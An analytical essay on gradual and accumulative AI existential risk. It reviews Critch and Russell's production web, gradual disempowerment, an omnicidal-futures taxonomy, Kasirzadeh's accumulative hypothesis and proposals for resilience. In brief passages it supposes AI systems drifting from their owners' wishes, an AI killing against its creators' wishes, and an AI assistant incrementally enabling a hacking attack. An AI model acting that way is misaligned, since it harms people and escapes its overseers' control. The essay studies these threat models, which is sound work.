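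The political response was much cooler. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Earlier in November, he had accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

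Trump's condition about China is an example of the third premise at the level of states. Each state may want more caution but fears being the only one to adopt it. The companies' appeals fit the same pattern, since a developer that wants to slow down has good reason to ask for a rule that binds its rivals. So far the premise has held up fairly well, except that people noticed the problem early.

The proposals also concern only a small number of frontier developers, whereas the production web grows out of decisions by thousands of ordinary firms. A small group is easier to coordinate, and limits on the most advanced models would slow the firms that rely on those models. But the limits would do little about automation with models already on sale.

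### Would automated firms still serve people?

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because firms answer to owners, customers and the law.

Critics object that the production web is a story about ordinary misalignment, in which AI systems don't do what their owners want, repeated across many companies. If each firm's AI faithfully served its shareholders, they argue, it would warn them that farmland and clean water were running out, and they would presumably tell it to stop. Critch and Russell's text partly supports this objection, because the companies' objectives are opaque networks that imitate the decisions of human business leaders, which is not the same as serving shareholders.

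One reply is that alignment comes in degrees, and competition can reduce it. A board might let its automated chief executive stop asking for approval because the meetings slow the company down, while wishing that every other board would keep its meetings. If every board does this, they create an economy that none of them wanted, even though each got the speed it asked for. The critics can answer that alignment research is meant to prevent systems from drifting away from their owners' wishes as soon as the owners stop checking.

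Much of this dispute depends on how much looking after people slows a firm's growth. Suppose two firms earn the same return on investment, but one reinvests 99% of its income while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold, and is still a major company. If the second firm instead reinvests as much as its rival, but human approval of its decisions halves its growth rate, it grows only 100-fold in the same period and ends up 1% of its rival's size.

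Sharing the proceeds of growth therefore costs little, but slowing down decisions may be ruinous. The critics are largely right if people can safely let well-aligned AI act quickly on their behalf. But if keeping AI aligned requires constant human checks, competition will penalise the firms that carry them out.

AI that serves its owners also does not by itself benefit people who own no shares. These people have some power as customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so most firms ultimately depend on human buyers. But about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI replaces that labour and governments don't redistribute the gains, many customers will have little to spend.

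Law is a stronger safeguard, though not a reliable one. US competition law focuses on consumer welfare, and Critch argued in a 2021 post that cheap goods would make it hard to prove harm. Critch and Russell point to oil companies, which have interfered with regulation in many countries, and tobacco companies, which did so for years. Both industries had human customers throughout, so an industry can do great damage without becoming a closed loop. But a government whose population was running out of food would have a strong reason to intervene, as long as it still depended on that population.

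### From the economy to culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep depending on their people. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. That need gives people influence even when they make no effort to use it. This influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

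AI could weaken both. A state that relied on taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and AI could also give it more power over what they believe. In culture, machines could displace people as artists and even as companions. Losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend their money on influencing policy and public opinion, then replace more workers under the friendlier rules. Kulveit and colleagues also use this amplifying feedback loop to answer those who expect people to notice the problem and stop it.

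They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say over how society uses its resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to detect, because economic growth and living standards could both look healthy.

Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could break this pattern, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, while AI may compete in nearly every kind of thinking. The historical record can't settle whether they are right, but a large and lasting fall from that level would be evidence for their view.

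Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the claim about states. Many of their governments give citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a state depends less on taxpayers. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state barely needed its people.

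Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow this process, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

### What TASRA left out

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify only events that kill all or almost all humans. They note that *TASRA* did not explicitly consider such events, or whether humans take part in causing a catastrophe and how many do. Their tree first separates events by whether anyone intended to kill, then sorts the intentional ones by who had that intention: a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. The AI category fills a gap in *TASRA*, which considers only the intentions of an AI's creators and so has no separate place for an AI that sets out to kill people against its creators'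 wishes.

The scenario for unintentional extinction resembles the production web, except that robots gain legal rights, earn and spend money, and vote. This removes two of the safeguards against the production web, since firms now have non-human customers and politicians have non-human voters. People become a minority of both consumers and voters, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve. The scenario requires legislatures to grant robots these rights, which they begin to do around 2028 or 2029. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

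Their taxonomy covers only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control.

### What can be done when nobody is in charge

Critch and Russell take food and drug regulation as their model. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage a population's mental health even if no one could detect it in a single meal. The US Food and Drug Administration guards against such harm by classifying and testing products and by requiring shops and pharmacies to keep legible records. Critch and Russell want comparable rules for algorithms, perhaps with reporting requirements for companies that use very large amounts of computing power.

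The comparison fails when systems interact, because an algorithm's effect can depend on how many copies are running, whereas lead is harmful regardless of what other people eat. In Critch and Russell's example, a bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a relaxing walk, but a million copies giving the same advice make the park terribly crowded.

Critch and Tsimerman therefore also call for one or more institutions to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide and to assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. These institutions would need sensitive information from companies, and their findings would matter little unless someone had the power to act on them. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that any way of preventing extinction requires that power to exist somewhere, but they leave open who should hold it.

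Reid and colleagues start from a more practical question: who can act when agents from different organisations meet? They distinguish three settings.

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | An internal system for processing claims | That organisation alone |
| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | A shared marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules |
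| Open | No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet | Each organisation for its own agents, with collective action for the rest |

They want an identifiable party to be accountable for every agent, partly because dismissal and legal liability can't deter the agent itself. That would make many failures easier to trace, but it would not resolve the purest cases of Type 1 harm, in which every agent has a responsible owner and no owner has done anything wrong. In the open setting, organisations can adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure such as identity registries, but nobody can compel other organisations to join.

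Companies were still cautious in mid-2026, but consumers' own agents were starting to use those companies' services. Consumers can deploy an agent without approval from a risk or compliance department.

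## Existential risk from accumulated smaller harms

A single AI shopping agent, biased hiring tool or batch of fake videos can't do much damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether many such harms could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

Writers on existential risk have usually pictured a sudden catastrophe. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, the view that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under her accumulative hypothesis, the risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up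 and gradually weaken society's resilience (its capacity to absorb a shock and recover) "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| How it spreads | Quickly, to every important part of society | Along particular routes, through clusters of connected institutions |
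| How catastrophe develops | One-way acceleration that nothing counteracts | Slow build-up, as disruptions interact and society gets worse at correcting itself |

Kasirzadeh analyses both routes by following a disturbance through four stages. It starts as a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. It then propagates to other systems that depend on the model. In the cascade stage, the errors grow as those systems build on the faulty output or as feedback amplifies them. The last stage is a transition, in which the whole system passes a tipping point, as glass under growing pressure holds until it shatters.

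She applies this to the world's economic, political and military subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and the gains go mostly to people who can afford to adapt. In politics, governments expand surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Military uses of AI affect the balance of power between states and which technologies states develop. A change in any of the three subsystems can spread to the others.

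### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

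The scenario is not evidence for the hypothesis, because Kasirzadeh chose every event in it. Even then, it ends with irreversible collapse as a serious possibility and not as a certainty. The argument behind it has five premises:

1. AI causes many local harms.
2. These harms interact across subsystems.
3. Together they wear down resilience faster than it recovers.
4. A trigger then causes collapse.
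5. The collapse is unrecoverable.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and there is some evidence for the second. COVID-19 began as a health crisis in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, so shocks can spread from one subsystem to another. Harms from AI can also combine in ways that a count of incidents would miss. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note that details a user shares with an assistant for separate tasks may reveal much more when combined. But they also note that repeated use can help people learn, and that studies of AI companions found short-lived reductions in loneliness. AI could therefore increase resilience as well as reduce it, and a list of harms doesn't show which effect is larger.

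Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience. AI-related harms remove 5 units a month and the society recovers 4, so it loses 1 a month overall. At the start it could survive a shock of 30 units, but after 75 months it has only 25 units left and could not. If it recovered 5 units a month, the harms would not accumulate, however long they continued. The third premise therefore depends on the rate of recovery, which Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate.

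### How past societies coped with repeated shocks

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough index of population. Populations that suffered downturns more often tended to shrink less in each one and recover better. This archaeological evidence doesn't involve AI, but it counts against the third premise because it suggests that societies learn to cope through frequent trouble.

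The finding may not carry over to AI. A population wiped out by a disaster could have no further downturns, so the record may overrepresent survivors. The median downturn also lasted 98 years, which gave people generations to adapt.

Evidence for the third premise comes from Pueblo farmers in what is now the southwestern United States between about AD 500 and 1300. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used tree rings to count how many trees people felled for building each year. Construction dropped sharply five times, in most cases as people gave up established settlements and styles of building and pottery. Before four of the five breaks, construction had been taking longer and longer to return to normal after each fluctuation. Scheffer and colleagues estimated a probability of about 0.4% that this pattern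 would arise by chance. Drought alone doesn't explain the breaks, because harvest conditions had sometimes been worse without causing one. The exception was the last break, when a severe climatic downturn coincided with the departure of all the remaining farmers from part of the region.

Both findings can be true if societies learn from shocks but not from a decline they don't notice. Banking is the model case in the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortages did not prompt stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves had fallen past a tipping point.

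### Can anyone measure the decline?

A common worry is that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to predict anything, since nobody could track countless small disruptions and their combined effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how AI affects society and helps identify what to monitor. Her reply gives a good reason to want monitoring but doesn't show that monitoring would work. She leaves the critical thresholds and the dynamic models to later research. Until someone supplies them, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a society that hasn't collapsed may still have some resilience left.

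The slow recovery that Scheffer and colleagues found is one possible warning sign. If a fraction *φ* of any disturbance remains after a year, the disturbance fades to less than a tenth of its size in 4 years when *φ* = 0.5, but takes 22 years when *φ* = 0.9. The variance of ordinary fluctuations is proportional to 1/(1 − *φ*²), so it roughly quadruples as *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer could therefore detect falling resilience from these fluctuations, without waiting for a disaster.

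But every period in Scheffer and colleagues' Pueblo study ended in a break, so the study can't show how often recovery slows without a break following. It also used eight centuries of annual data on a single activity. Nobody has a comparable record for AI's effects on society, and it isn't obvious what to count.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and presents them as an illustration of the method. An indicator would support the accumulative hypothesis only if it changed before real breakdowns and not at other times.

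### Resistance and reform

People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario has only amplifying feedback, with society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička adds that AI will affect countries differently, and that the European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses.

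Jedlička also argues that people may react to superhuman AI before it exists. If enough of them expect it, their response could redirect its development or even prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity". Some people have already begun to react this way, as the 2026 calls to slow AI development show, though those calls have not yet changed much.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she asks in a footnote when damping feedback would no longer contain the damage. In her account, citizens also oppose surveillance and crowds riot after the blackouts, but in both cases the resistance makes things worse. She and Jedlička disagree mainly about whether resistance repairs the damage or adds to it.

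Suppose the society in the invented example still loses 5 units a month, but now repairs a share *r* of the accumulated damage each month, because people react more strongly as conditions get worse. The damage levels off at 5/*r* units, where repairs equal losses. If *r* is 10%, it levels off at 50 units, and the society can always survive a shock of 30. But Kasirzadeh expects accumulated damage to reduce a society's ability to correct itself. If *r* falls to 5% when the damage is near 50, the damage starts climbing toward 100, and after about 10 months a shock of 30 would be fatal.

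Jedlička doesn't show which way *r* would move. He expects conflict, possibly violent, between groups that depend on AI and groups that have lost work or autonomy to it. Such conflict could itself wear down institutions. He also accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power, and that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

Resistance also requires people to notice the harm. Li and colleagues give three reasons why slower harms are not obvious in the way that losing a job is. They lack a dramatic moment that attracts attention. Their causes are hard to establish. For example, a user who grows isolated while relying on an assistant may have turned to it because they were already lonely. They are also hard to measure, because an average can hide a group that is doing badly. Protest is therefore more likely to limit job losses than a slow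 decline in trust or independent judgement.

### Is the final trigger decisive after all?

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Her own hypothesis also ends with a triggering event, so Ord could object that she has only described what leads up to it. Her MISTER scenario makes this objection harder to answer because it includes a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which is an enormous shock.

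One test for telling the two routes apart is whether the same trigger would have caused an unrecoverable collapse in a healthy society. The catastrophe is decisive if it would, but if the society would have recovered, the earlier damage was an essential part of the cause. In the first version of the invented example, a shock of 30 is fatal only after years of decline, so that catastrophe is accumulative. MISTER is harder to classify because Kasirzadeh doesn't say how a resilient world would have coped with the attack.

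The difference is one of degree, because a weaker society needs a smaller trigger. Li and colleagues likewise say that studying events is compatible with studying long-term patterns. A trigger may not be necessary. In the same example, resilience reaches zero after 100 months without any shock, which is closer to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Decisive risks can build up too. Vredenburgh notes that each slightly more advanced AI system may add only a little to the probability of extinction, while the total becomes large. If each of 1,000 releases independently carried a hypothetical 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. A regulator who judged each release separately might reasonably approve them all.

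### Could humanity recover?

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, but the world economy still recovered.

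A stronger reply is that a global collapse leaves survivors with no unaffected neighbours. The last Pueblo farmers could move south and southeast, whereas people in MISTER would find the same crisis wherever they went. That would make recovery slower and harder, but would not by itself make the collapse an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that it is easier to show that AI could severely disrupt civilisation than that the damage would be permanent. A disaster may not be existential if people survive and can rebuild and regain control over their future.

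Some who have studied recovery from collapse are fairly optimistic. In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished*, Haydn Belfield summarises his book chapter on collapse, saying that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely. Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote a series of articles on rebuilding civilisation, takes a similar view of extinction in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Neither assessment rules out a collapse that leaves behind engineered pathogens or hostile AI systems, which would threaten survivors in addition to the loss of resilience.

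The fifth premise is therefore the weakest. Kasirzadeh allows for a more modest version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. That version needs only the first four premises, and it would still justify most of the policies she proposes.

### Monitoring and resilience

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict development rules and coordinated emergency responses. She would combine this with many separate bodies for accumulative risks, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

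Vredenburgh suggests borrowing another tool from finance, the stress test. Central banks use stress tests to estimate whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might check whether hospitals or courts could keep working if a widely used model failed. Unlike a count of past incidents, a stress test can reveal weaknesses before anything goes wrong. But researchers would first have to develop such tests for social systems, which are harder to model than a bank's balance sheet.

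Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, work on manipulation, surveillance or discrimination may also reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm threatens humanity's survival, and these harms deserve attention even if none does.

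Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, approaches the problem from the technical side. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks aligning each AI system is not enough, because alignment at one level doesn't guarantee good results at the next. Many public institutions, for example, rely on comments and applications taking time to write. AI agents that faithfully help their users could submit so many that officials can't cope, although no agent has done anything wrong. In another example, an AI system explains unfamiliar software to a group of hackers. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

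Großmann therefore wants society to invest in resilience now, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. He recommends continuous monitoring of AI's effects instead of one-time certification, clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent, and quick cooperation between developers and affected institutions when something goes wrong.

The case for resilience doesn't depend on Großmann's more controversial claim that nobody can solve alignment in general. It only requires that aligned systems can still do harm together. But resilience, like alignment, comes without guarantees, and Großmann doesn't say how much would be enough. Resilience is better suited to accumulated harms, which leave time for repair, than to a superintelligence that can disable the institutions meant to contain it. Großmann still regards alignment as an important way to control risk.
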